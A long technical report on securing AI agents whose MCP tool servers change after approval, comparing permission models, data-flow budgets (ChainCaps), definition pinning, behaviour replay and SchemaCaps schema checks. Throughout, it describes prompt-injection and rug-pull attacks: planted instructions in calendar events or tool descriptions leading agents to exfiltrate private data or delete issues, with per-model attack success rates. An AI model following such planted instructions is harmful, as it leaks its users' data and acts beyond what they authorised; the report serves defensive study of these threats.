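The agent's sign-in can be too broad as well. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. If the team member had signed in with read-only access, the tracker would have refused to delete an issue, whatever the client did with the new tool list. Read-only access would also block deletions attempted through a hidden change in a tool's behaviour, but it would not stop a malicious server from sending an outsider any data it is allowed to read.

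### What doesn't carry over

Chrome can compare permissions automatically because every extension chooses from the same list, written by the browser maker. Firefox has a similar list of about two dozen permissions that trigger a message, and Mozilla also wrote the messages, such as "Access browsing history". Cloud providers keep adding actions to their lists, but they define and enforce each one themselves.

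An MCP vendor invents its own tools and describes them in free text. The tracker's vendor could call its sharing tool `share_file`, `sync_attachment` or `notify_client`, and a program that compared only names couldn't tell from any of them that the tool sends files to outsiders. A program can also compare input schemas, but they don't specify what the server does with the arguments.

On Android, permissions that developers define themselves can leave data exposed. An app can guard its data with a custom permission that other apps may request. Unless the developer chooses a stricter protection level, Android grants the permission to any app that requests it, without prompting the user or listing the permission in the settings. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which such a permission exposed data such as contacts, text messages, login credentials or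 medical records. They used test apps to confirm that such data was readable on Android 16.

An app can't use a new permission in its manifest until the developer writes code for it, but a model can call a new tool as soon as it has read the definition. The definition can affect the model's behaviour even if the model never calls the tool. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that a tool's metadata becomes part of the context the agent uses to make decisions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore describes malicious tool changes as a supply-chain attack with an added "semantic layer". A hostile server can misuse another server's tools through its own tool descriptions alone, as in the puppet attacks on email tools, whereas a browser extension can't borrow another extension's permissions by rewriting its own description.

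Browsers and phones can ask for permission because someone is using the device, but many agents run on a schedule or in the background. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, noted in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, in which the agent carries out many actions without asking the user first, the default in Claude Code on three of its plans. Model Context Protocol wrote in March that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. A prompt about a new tool might go unanswered or hold up the work until someone responds.

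GitHub's rule suits these agents best, because GitHub Apps also run unattended. GitHub emails the account owner, who can answer days later. An agent product could do the same for new tools, although someone would still have to read the email.

A remote server also provides no package to inspect. Manifest V3 bans remotely hosted code in Chrome extensions, but a remote tool server consists entirely of such code. According to Shen and colleagues, trust in MCP rests only on a server's web address or, for a local server, its file path. In a staged test by Ameur and colleagues, a behaviour change that left the definition unchanged got past all six client rules they tried, including exact pinning.

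### How tools combine

An agent can pass data between tools from different servers, so what a new tool lets it do depends on the tools it already has. Suppose an agent has ten tools that read private data, such as payroll records and customer emails, and none that can send anything outside the company. If a vendor then adds a tool that sends external messages, the agent can use it to send out data from any of the ten.

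If *r* tools can read private data and *s* tools can send data out, there are *r* × *s* direct routes. With ten reading tools, a second sending tool would bring the total to 20, and an eleventh reading tool would then add two more. A reviewer who looked only at the messaging tool would see one ordinary function and miss these routes.

*Trivial Trojans* (2025), which demonstrated the theft of banking data through a malicious server, warns that each new server "exponentially expands the attack surface". That overstates the growth in direct routes, though the number of longer call sequences can grow very quickly. The number of routes is also a poor measure of danger, because an attacker needs only one. The first tool that can send data out therefore matters most, and a check on that tool can cover all ten routes.

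*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that prompt injection can make an agent send private data to an attacker if the agent has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally.

The tracker's server already provided two of these capabilities in week one, because `read_issue` returned both the company's private plans and bug reports written by strangers. `share_file` added the third. Other tools can complete the trifecta less obviously. Willison warns that any tool that can make a web request can carry data out, even if it only loads an image.

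Few servers seem to have every capability that an attack of this kind needs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found 370 with at least one tool that could contribute to such an attack, but only two with all three of the necessary capabilities. A company that reviewed servers one at a time could therefore approve nearly all of them and still assemble a dangerous agent.

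Model Context Protocol likewise describes risk in its own standard as "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers. It cites a demonstration in which an attacker put instructions in a calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server, then carried out the attack with a separate tool for running code on the user's computer.

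### Limits on combined powers

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three properties, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent or another reliable method to check what it does. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta, which concerns data theft. For example, `delete_issue` gives an agent property C because deleting an issue changes something, even though it sends nothing to an attacker.

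A developer can follow this rule at launch and break it later without doing anything. The tracker agent had only A and B in week one, and the vendor's update added C. The company would have to check the tool list against the rule every time the list changed.

Meta suggests that developers could declare an agent's Rule of Two configuration to the tools it calls, so that a forbidden action fails or requires extra approval. This would help with honest servers, but a hostile one could ignore the declaration. Meta also acknowledges that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background agents, and that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that never reads outside text could still delete the wrong issue.

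*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) restricts where data can go instead of which tools an agent has. In the paper's example, an agent reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, yet confidential salaries leave the company. *ChainCaps* calls this "permission laundering" and cites an earlier study, *ChainFuzzer*, which found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

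ChainCaps gives each piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the widest budget the company allows for anything tool *t* produces. Suppose the agent may only display the salaries to the user, but may display or email the industry figures. If the summarising tool allows both destinations, the summary's budget is {display} ∩ {display, email} = {display}, so ChainCaps lets the agent show the summary to the user but blocks the email. An intersection can remove destinations but never add them, so no chain of tools can send the salaries to a destination they weren't originally allowed. The company can still make an exception by issuing a signed, single-use token.

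ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers. It can't detect which parts of a model's context went into an email, so it treats everything the model has read as having gone into it. This strengthens the protection but also blocks harmless work. On difficult harmless tasks, the false alarm rate was 45 percent, which fell to 20 percent when the proxy started fresh for each task.

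In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave five models 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs of each:

| Model | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The models still completed 96 to 100 percent of the harmless tasks. The attack tasks were built around dangerous combinations, so the rates in the middle column don't show how often ordinary agents leak data. The attacks that remained mostly used routes the proxy couldn't fully observe, such as a script the agent wrote to run later.

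A limit on data suits changing servers well, because nobody has to foresee the new tool. If the tracker's files had carried a display-only budget since week one, ChainCaps could have stopped `share_file` from sending them in week six, provided the proxy recognised that the tool sends data. The proxy checks unfamiliar tools for telltale words in their names and descriptions, which the vendor writes. This method caught every sending or writing tool in the researchers' collection, but it also raised many false alarms, and a hostile vendor could choose words that avoid detection.

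For familiar tools, ChainCaps relies on manifests, in which the company records what each tool can do and which data it may handle. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 percent of attacks and let the agent complete only half of the harmless tasks. If the vendor widens `search_issues` to send results to a web address and nobody updates its manifest, the proxy may still treat it as a read-only tool. The company would therefore still need to review changed tools.

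### Is this ordinary supply-chain security?

Arguably, none of this needs a new field of security. A tool server is software from an outside supplier, and companies already know how to check where software comes from, verify signatures, control updates and limit a program's access. Shen and colleagues classify rug pulls under "Identity, Trust & Supply Chain" and recommend familiar remedies such as signing. Ameur and colleagues call the growth of permissions through updates a classic problem.

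This view fits the recorded harm well. A company that inspected new npm packages before installing them could have caught the malicious line in postmark-mcp, and an ordinary check of the publisher was the right defense against the fake cryptocurrency servers. Supply-chain security covers most of the problem of hostile code in local servers.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless argue that attacks through tool descriptions have "no direct equivalent in classical software security". They consider it artificial to call these attacks supply-chain compromise, because the attacker can influence the agent without changing any executable code. The attacks seem less new than Shen and colleagues suggest. Security researchers have long studied the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority, and MCP-38 lists that problem among its threats. With an agent, though,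 the attacker can do this in plain English, which a scanner for malicious code may miss.

The supply-chain view helps least when an honest vendor adds a useful feature. The tracker's update could pass every supply-chain check because it came from the right company, carried a valid signature and contained no malware. The team would still have to decide whether its agent should be able to delete issues, and whether an agent that reads strangers' bug reports should also be able to send files.

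## Does pinning keep an agent's powers stable?

Pinning means recording what someone approved and refusing, or at least flagging, anything that differs. A client can pin a server's package version, tool definitions or remote address, but each pin covers only what it records, so some changes go unchecked.

| Pinned item | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | A local server updating itself at the next start | New versions of other packages it loads; code it downloads while running |
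| Tool definition | Reworded descriptions, widened arguments and, in some designs, new tools | Hidden behaviour changes |
| Remote address | A registry entry that sends the client to another host | Anything the operator changes at the same address |

### Package versions

A team can pin a local server by adding a version number to its start command. With `npx -y tracker-server@1.4.2` instead of `npx -y tracker-server`, the machine keeps fetching version 1.4.2 until someone edits the line. If the vendor adds `delete_issue` in version 1.5.0, the team doesn't get it. Pinning postmark-mcp to a version before the malicious 1.0.16 would also have protected its users.

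The command pins one package, but that package usually depends on many others, and its developer may accept a range of versions for each. For example, `^1.2.0` accepts 1.2.0 and any later version below 2.0.0. npm installs the newest version that fits, so installing the same release of a server in March and in June can produce different code.

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project's dependency tree. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) explains that only the project at the root of the tree can use one. A server's vendor therefore can't pass its lock file on to users. A company can get around this by creating its own root project, installing the server there once, keeping the lock file and starting the server from that installed copy.

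He and his co-authors also simulated a year of npm installations in which projects pinned only their direct dependencies. Pinning left the projects with more outdated and vulnerable code. It also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 packages in their tree, about 26 percent of the GitHub projects studied. The researchers attribute this to how npm resolves versions. It can install several versions of one package, so when a pin conflicts with another package's requirements, npm may add a second, unpinned copy.

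Pinning a tool server still blocks a malicious release of the server itself, like the one in the postmark-mcp case, so "futile" is too strong a word here. The study does show that pinning one line doesn't stop the rest of a program from changing. Shen and colleagues describe a further gap, in which a server downloads its main code from an outside host each time it runs. Neither a version number nor a lock file covers that code.

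### Remote addresses

A remote server has no package for the customer to pin, but the client can record the host it first connected to. Kraishan recommends recording both this host and package digests as a stopgap, because some registry entries have moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan also wants the registry to treat a new host as a breaking release that requires fresh consent.

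An address pin would trigger a prompt for routine moves between hosting providers as well as for takeovers, though rarely for a server that moves once in several years. The bigger weakness is that most changes to a remote server don't involve a move, as when the tracker's vendor added its two tools at the address the team had approved.

### Pinning a definition step by step

Definition pinning works for local and remote servers because both send the client a tool list. The vendor might add an optional `deliver_to` argument to `search_issues` that sends the results to a web address.

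1. **Put the definition in a standard form.** JSON allows the same content in many layouts, so the client removes unnecessary spaces and sorts the field names. Otherwise, a harmless change in the order of the fields would look like a new definition. The approved version becomes:

```json
{"description":"Find issues that match a query","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"required":["query"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_issues"}
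```

2. **Compute a digest.** The client passes this text through SHA-256, a standard function for computing digests. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same digest. Call the result *D*₁.

3. **Store the digest at approval.** The client saves *D*₁ with the names of the server and the tool. It should save the definition too, because a digest can reveal that something changed but not what.

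4. **Compare at each listing.** The next list contains this definition, which gives a different digest, *D*₂:

```json
{"description":"Find issues that match a query","inputSchema":{"properties":{"deliver_to":{"type":"string"},"query":{"type":"string"}},"required":["query"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_issues"}
```

5. **Block on a difference.** Since *D*₂ ≠ *D*₁, the client hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until someone approves the new version.

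In step 4, the client has to treat a missing stored digest as a difference. `delete_issue` has never had a stored digest, so a client that only checks for changed digests would not flag it and would let the tracker's update through.

### Working designs

MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and their tool servers, follows these steps and blocks new tools as well as changed ones. According to MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine*, a tool that appears after the first approved list gets the status "pending", and one whose digest differs gets "changed". The agent cannot find or call a tool with either status. A reviewer sees the old and new definitions together. In the documentation's example, a tool for deleting code repositories gains an instruction to send their contents to an outside site before deleting them.

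MCPProxy blocks a changed tool completely, so the agent in the example would lose its search function until someone reviewed `deliver_to`. ChatGPT's frozen snapshot is less disruptive because it keeps the old definition in use.

The Vercel AI SDK reports changes to tools but doesn't block them. Version 7.0.19 added two functions for this, and their code appears in a comparison of releases by Socket, a software-security company. The first computes a digest of each tool's title, description and input schema. The second compares two sets of digests and lists the added, removed and changed tools separately. The developer has to call the functions, save the approved set of digests and write any code that blocks tools. A developer who checks only the "changed" list will miss a new tool such as `delete_issue`, which appears in the "added" list.

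Another Vercel tool avoids the comparison by copying a server's tool definitions into a file in the application's code. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* explains that new tools and arguments then reach the model only when a developer regenerates the file. The developer can also leave tools out or narrow the values an argument accepts. To justify this approach, the post gives an example similar to the tracker's, in which a read-only server adds a delete function. It also acknowledges that calls still go to the live server.

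mcp-scan had an early version of pinning and then lost it. Invariant Labs launched the scanner ten days after publishing its warning about rug pulls, and Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) advertised "Tool Pinning" as a defence. But it compared only descriptions, as Ameur and colleagues found, so it would have missed `deliver_to`, and version 0.4.6 dropped it altogether. PyPI's *mcp-scan* page for version 0.4 still lists detection of changed tools and a command for approving digests, but neither appears in the documentation of the scanner's successor, Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk.

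The instructions for both scanners tell users to run the latest release, which leaves the scanners open to the same silent changes they were meant to catch in other software. Anyone who followed the instructions probably lost the check the next time they ran a scan, without being asked.

mcp-warden stores the approved definitions in a signed lock file and compares them with the live server whenever a developer submits a change to the application's code. If the server has added, removed or changed a tool, the check fails and the new build doesn't go out, according to mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?*. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a similar lock file. These checks suit local servers, which tend to change when the application does. A remote server can change between two builds. If the tracker's vendor adds `delete_issue` on Tuesday and the team's next build is on Friday,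 an agent already in use could have the tool for three days, unless something else checks the list.

### Signed definitions

*ETDI* proposes that vendors sign each tool definition with a cryptographic key. The definition includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and any change requires a new version. The client first checks the signature against the vendor's public key. It then asks the user to approve a tool it hasn't seen before, a new version of a known tool, or a definition that has changed without a new version number. The client's policy determines what happens when the server presents an older version.

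Unlike an ordinary digest, the signature protects against impersonation. A stranger can copy the tracker's definitions word for word but can't sign them with the vendor's key. This only works if clients have a trustworthy way to get each vendor's key. The proposal suggests distributing keys through a registry or with the application, and the researchers built a demonstration in MCP's Python toolkit.

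A signature identifies who published a definition but doesn't show whether a change to it is acceptable. A vendor that turns hostile can sign a malicious update. It can also change the code and leave the signed definition alone, which is roughly what the wallpaper tool does in the proposal's example. To address this, ETDI includes in the definition a digest of the contract for the API behind the tool, so changing the contract forces a new version. But the vendor supplies that digest, and the code can start uploading files without any change to its published contract.

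The designs differ most in how they treat new tools and the first list they see:

| Design | New tool | Changed tool | First list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPProxy | Blocks it | Blocks it | Approves it automatically if the server is trusted |
| Vercel AI SDK, optional check | Reports it as added | Reports it as changed | Uses whatever the developer saved |
| Vercel, copied definitions | Leaves it out | Keeps the old definition | Goes into the application's code, where developers can review it |
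| mcp-scan, version 0.4.2 | Not documented | Flags a reworded description | Not documented |
| mcp-warden | Fails the check | Fails the check | Records a person's approval |
| ETDI (proposal) | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user after checking the signature |

The digests in MCPProxy and the Vercel check also leave out a tool's labels. If a vendor adds a read-only label to a tool that can write data, neither digest changes, even though some clients skip confirmation for tools with that label.

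### Trust on first use

MCPProxy's automatic approval of the first list is a form of trust on first use, in which a program accepts whatever it sees at first and checks later connections against it. This spares the user a long initial review, but if the first version is bad, it becomes the approved standard. People who first installed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious release, and the pin might have kept them on it.

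A user can also reset the approved list by accident. When a user removes a server, MCPProxy deletes its records for that server. If someone removes the tracker's server to fix a connection problem and then adds it back as a trusted server, they approve every tool on its list, including `delete_issue` and `share_file`. MCPProxy does hold back the whole list if the server is under quarantine. It quarantines servers that an AI client adds, and a user can choose that setting for any server.

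### Replaying recorded calls

Even a perfect record of a tool's definitions would not reveal a hidden change in its behaviour. *ProbeID* tries to detect such changes by pinning what the tool returns. At approval, the system generates test calls from the tool's input schema, including boundary values and missing optional fields, and saves the answers. Later, it repeats a secret selection of those calls and measures how much the new answers differ from the saved ones, ignoring fields that should change every time, such as timestamps.

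The researchers tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, repeating the recorded calls eleven times. At the start, they made each call three times to measure how much the answers normally varied. Seven tools later gave answers that differed by more than that, although every server's recorded version stayed the same.

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
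| 1 recommender for AWS documentation | Its suggestions, a little after a day and completely by day 55 | The documentation service it queries, though the exact cause is unknown |
| 2 file tools and 1 reference tool | The wording of error messages | A different version of a validation library after reinstallation |

The first four changes came from services outside the servers, so they don't count as failures of version pinning. The last three do, because the servers' toolkit accepted a range of versions for its validation library, but they were harmless. Only about 5 percent of the tools therefore changed because pinning a server's version didn't fix the versions of the code it depends on. As far as the published answers show, none of the seven gained a power, and the researchers found no sign of malice.

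The researchers also left three tools out of the count. Two belonged to a test program whose connection had failed from the start. The third listed the folders it was allowed to read, and its output changed because someone had renamed a folder on the researchers' machine. A product that blocked every change would have stopped that tool too.

The fraction of answers that changed matters for detection. If a tool misbehaves on a share *φ* of possible inputs, then *m* random test calls have a probability of

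1 − (1 − *φ*)^*m*

of hitting at least one of them. With *φ* = 0.15 and eight calls, this is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 percent, which matches what the researchers measured on a live server that they had altered. If a tool misbehaves on one input in a hundred, 32 calls find it only 28 percent of the time. An attacker who waits for a particular customer's name could stay out of reach of any realistic number of tests.

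In another experiment, the researchers secretly replaced four servers with versions that had identical definitions but returned some wrong values. An agent then worked on 16 tasks. It received wrong values in 15 of them without the check, and in nine when each check made up to 512 test calls. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools worked on stored tables of numbers, but its test calls named tables that did not exist. The benchmark scored every task as successful with and without the check, so the usual measures of an agent's performance would not have revealed the problem.

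The check also needs many calls. With honest servers, it raised no false alarms but made 135,111 test calls to verify tools for an agent that made 1,417 calls of its own. A simpler test for exact equality needed far fewer calls and did about as well, but it suits tools that always give the same answer, unlike the tracker's `search_issues`, which gives a new answer whenever someone files an issue.

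Some changes don't show up in a tool's answers. The altered postmark-mcp could report that an email had been sent, just as before, while a copy went to the attacker. Testing such a tool also means sending real emails or building a sandbox in which nothing leaves the machine. The eleven-week study used only read-only tools for this reason, so its results don't cover tools that delete and send, the ones a company would most want to keep stable.

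### Missed fixes, broken tools and repeated questions

A version pin blocks fixes as well as attacks. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of Java packages, uses the term "stale pin" for an outdated version that a developer kept even though a compatible upgrade was available. It suggests that developers may fear an upgrade will break their project or introduce a new vulnerability. That fear is reasonable, but the old version may contain a flaw that attackers already know about.

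In a survey cited by He et al., experts and developers ranked pinning among the three safeguards with the best value against supply-chain attacks, but npm developers in another survey generally saw pinned dependencies as a sign of future trouble. Malicious updates are rarer than ordinary vulnerabilities, but they can do damage immediately, whereas many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. That seems a good reason to pin the version of a tool server with access to a company's email or files, provided that somebody watches for security fixes.

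Definition pinning conflicts less with security fixes, because a remote vendor's fix runs on the vendor's machines whichever definition the client holds. The two conflict only if the fix also changes the definition, for example by restricting which file paths a tool accepts. MCPProxy would then block the tool until someone approved the change, even though the change made the tool safer.

Pinning can also break tools. A tool in ChatGPT's frozen snapshot can fail when the vendor renames an argument, and a local server pinned to an old version can fail in a similar way when the online service behind it changes.

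Pinning can also burden users with repeated requests for approval. In the pilot by Ameur and colleagues, pinning full definitions would have produced 2,004 requests to re-approve existing tools across 39 packages. MCPProxy lets users turn off these requests for a server, and its notice about blocked tools includes a hint on how to do it. According to its documentation, turning them off also removes the protection against rug pulls.

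### Waiting before an update

A company can wait a few days before installing each release, instead of always running the newest version or pinning one permanently. The delay gives other people and automated scanners time to find malicious code. If the release contains a security fix, the company stays exposed for days rather than months.

GitHub added such a delay, which it calls a cooldown, to its update tool Dependabot in July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found 135 that had adopted it by the end of April 2026. The researchers could identify a motive in 92 cases, and in 83 of them it was security. Among projects that kept the feature, most set one general delay, and 64.3 percent of those delays were seven days. One project misspelled the setting, so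 its updates continued without a delay.

The study covers adoption, and nobody has yet measured how many attacks the delays prevented. Evidence from browser extensions suggests that a seven-day delay would help against some attacks. It would have outlasted the malicious Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet updates and many of those in the six-year study of Chrome extensions, but it would have done little against ShadyPanda's update, which went unreported for more than a year.

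Dependabot also allows separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, though fewer than 10 percent of the configurations used any one of these settings. Letting patches through sooner would speed up security fixes. It would also help attackers, who choose the version number and can label malicious code as a patch.

During the delay, a company can test the new release on a separate machine with no access to real data. It can compare the tool list with the pinned one, replay recorded calls and watch where the server sends data. Watching where data goes might have exposed the extra recipient in postmark-mcp, which would not have shown up in the tool definitions or in the answers to replayed calls. The customer of a remote server can't test a new release this way before it takes effect unless the vendor keeps the old version running alongside the new one.

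A client could still hold back new definitions from a remote server for a week to give researchers time to report a poisoned description. But the delay wouldn't make `delete_issue` any more suitable for the team's agent.

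## Can a client ask only when a change adds power?

With a full pin, the client asks someone to re-approve a tool after any change, even a corrected spelling mistake in its description. Ameur and colleagues propose SchemaCaps, a rule under which the client compares what the old and new versions of a tool accept and asks only if the new version could give the agent more power. On real releases, SchemaCaps required about a third as many re-approvals of existing tools as a full pin. Part of that reduction comes from ignoring reworded descriptions, and the rule can miss a new argument if the tool's original schema was loosely written.

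### A choice of shell in Desktop Commander

Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander added a `shell` argument to its `execute_command` tool. The release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, describe it as a convenience. Windows users can switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt, and Mac users can add `"shell": "/bin/zsh"` to a single call.

Letting an agent choose its shell can weaken a company's existing policy. Suppose the policy blocks `rm`, the command that deletes files in a Unix shell. PowerShell can delete the same files with `Remove-Item`, which the policy doesn't block. If the server runs whatever program the agent names, the agent could also choose Python as its shell and delete the files with a line of Python.

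The same release added `set_config_value`, a tool that can change the default shell, the list of blocked commands and the folders the server may open. An administrator who refused the `shell` argument but approved this tool would still let the agent switch shells. The release notes advise users to change the configuration in a separate chat from their main work. But many users may have received the update before reading them because, according to Desktop Commander, the standard installation updates itself when the user restarts Claude.

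### Old calls and new powers

The update to `execute_command` was backward compatible and still added power. Other updates do only one of these things, or neither:

| Change to `search_issues` | Do old calls still work? | Does the agent gain power? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an optional `deliver_to` address for the results | Yes | Yes |
| Adds an optional limit on the number of results | Yes | No |
| Adds `deliver_to` and requires it in every call | No | Yes |
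| Makes the existing `project` argument required | No | No |

A client therefore has to distinguish arguments that grant power from those that only filter or page through results. Ameur and colleagues call the first kind "authority-bearing". The client keeps its own list of harmless arguments and treats all others as authority-bearing. The list is empty by default, so every argument counts as authority-bearing, and a vendor gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name. With an empty list, the client would also ask about the limit on results.

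Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts, *K* the arguments that matter, and π_*K*[*S*] the combinations of values those arguments can take in accepted calls. An update from *S* to *S′* may pass silently only if

π_*K*[*S′*] ⊆ π_*K*[*S*]

This means the new version must not accept any values for those arguments that the old one refused. Backward compatibility requires the reverse, [*S*] ⊆ [*S′*], so that the new version accepts every value the old one did. AWS offers a similar check for cloud policies, but the researchers found no MCP client in their survey that makes this comparison for tools.

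### A safe change and an unsafe one

Suppose the tracker's vendor had written a stricter schema for `search_issues`:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "query": {"type": "string"},
    "project": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["query"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting makes the object "closed", so the schema rejects any argument it doesn't declare. The vendor then makes `project` required and limits it to `web` or `mobile`. The client goes through these steps:

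1. It checks that the server's identity is the same, that nobody has newly marked an argument as harmless, and that the vendor hasn't changed the tool's labels to indicate more risk, for example by dropping the read-only label.
2. It compares the input schemas. If only the tool's title or description had changed, the update would pass here.
3. It looks for conditions in the old schema that link several arguments, and finds none.
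4. It compares the arguments one by one. `query` is the same. `project` could previously be any text or absent, and the two values it can take now were both allowed before.
5. It records the new schema as the approved one and adds a signed entry to its log.

Nobody has to approve this change. An agent that leaves out `project` will now get an error, but it hasn't gained any power.

If the vendor adds an optional `deliver_to` instead, the update fails at step 4 because the argument could only be absent before and can now be any text. The client hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it until someone approves the new version or tightens the policy on its arguments. If the vendor later removes `deliver_to`, the client can restore the tool without asking.

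The client treats a missing argument as a separate value because the server decides what to do without it. If `project` changes from required to optional, an agent can leave it out and the server might search every project, so the client asks. It also asks if the vendor removes a required argument or if an argument starts to accept `null`. JSON Schema's *object*, part of the guide to the language vendors use to write these schemas, explains that `null` is not the same as a missing value.

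Changes to defaults need a separate check. According to JSON Schema's *Annotations*, a validator doesn't use a declared default to fill in a missing value, so comparing only which calls are accepted would miss a changed default. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* gives an example from GitHub's tool server. In version 1.3.0, a call that created a repository without specifying `private` made it public, but in version 1.4.0 the same call made it private. The update made the call safer, but returning to the older version would undo that change. SchemaCaps asks when a default declared in the schema changes, but it can't detect one that exists only in the server's code.

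### Tools that were open from the start

An object is open unless its schema closes it, so a call may include arguments that the schema doesn't mention. If a vendor opens a closed object, SchemaCaps asks for approval, because no policy can name those arguments in advance. If it didn't ask, a vendor could open the object in one release and declare `deliver_to` in the next. The second release would look like a restriction, since an open object already accepts any value for `deliver_to`.

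This leaves a gap for tools that were open when someone approved them. The tracker's original schema for `search_issues` didn't set `additionalProperties`, so it was open. By the rule's definition, `deliver_to` could already take any value, and declaring it as text narrows the schema. The update would pass silently, even though the old server would probably have ignored the argument. A schema pin would have caught it. A client could avoid the problem by treating every approved object as closed, but it would ask more questions. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many of the changes that passed silently in their pilot were of this kind.

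Conditions that link arguments cause extra questions. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path`, and an update drops that requirement. A call could already omit either argument, so comparing the arguments one at a time finds no difference, but a call can now omit both. SchemaCaps asks about any schema change if the old schema had such a condition. These questions may become more common because a Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal would let input schemas use more of these conditions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that the July 2026 revision of MCP supports richer schemas.

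### What the proof covers

A vendor might try to add power through a series of updates that each look harmless. Ameur and colleagues prove that this can't work if the client compares each pair of schemas correctly. Let Auth(*S*, *P*) be the calls that schema *S* accepts and policy *P* allows. If every update from *S*₀ to *S*ₙ passes silently and the list of harmless arguments stays the same, then

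π_*K* Auth(*S*ₙ, *P*) ⊆ π_*K* Auth(*S*₀, *P*)

This holds because inclusion carries over from one version to the next. If the third version accepts nothing beyond the second, and the second accepts nothing beyond the first, then the third accepts nothing beyond the first. The researchers checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

The proof doesn't cover the software that compares the schemas. The researchers used an existing tool, jsonsubschema, which wrongly reported that one schema fitted inside another in 37 of 314 test cases where the answer should have been no. After they fixed one cause and added a two-second search for counterexamples, no wrong answers remained in the test.

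Another test exposed a fault in the rule itself. Among 330 generated changes that added power, an earlier version of SchemaCaps let 27 through, mostly because it overlooked arguments that the vendor had removed. The corrected version let none through in this test or a second one. It also asked in 46 percent of the cases where a change added no power.

Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* that comparing schemas is EXPTIME-complete, so a program can always find the answer, but some cases may take exponentially long. They correct Ameur and colleagues, who describe the problem as undecidable in general. Baazizi and Ghelli's team also present an algorithm that is as fast as jsonsubschema's on every inclusion jsonsubschema can prove, and that can settle the cases where jsonsubschema gives up. SchemaCaps could probably make fewer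 mistakes by using this algorithm, but it wouldn't ask many fewer questions, because the pilot had only 20 undecided cases.

### Thirty-nine real servers

Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on npm and PyPI packages released between January 2025 and September 2026. They chose MCP's official example servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party npm servers that would run with dummy credentials. They used at most 20 releases of each server. They managed to start 604 releases of 39 servers and compared each release with the same server's next one.

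The input schema of an existing tool changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 (71 percent) widened something. The commonest kinds of widening were:

| Change | Compatible changes that included it |
|---|---|
| New argument on a closed object | 167 |
| Wider range of values for an argument | 134 |
| Closed object opened to undeclared arguments | 129 |
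| Required argument made optional | 45 |

A widened argument may be harmless. A program that searched for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes. The researchers confirmed 66 and found 10 more that it had missed, so at least 76 changes affected an argument with real authority. These arguments include GitLab's `target_project_id`, which chooses a project, and the web-scraping company Firecrawl's `webhookUrl`, which sets where data goes.

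These judgements came from the study's authors. Two of them labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84 percent, and a third settled the 29 disagreements. They worked without seeing the program's labels, so those labels couldn't influence them, but outside reviewers might have labelled some arguments differently.

All 84 flagged changes came from six servers, none of them official examples, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One of the two added a pair of arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The pilot included no remote servers. It shows that compatible updates can add real power, but not how often they do so across all servers.

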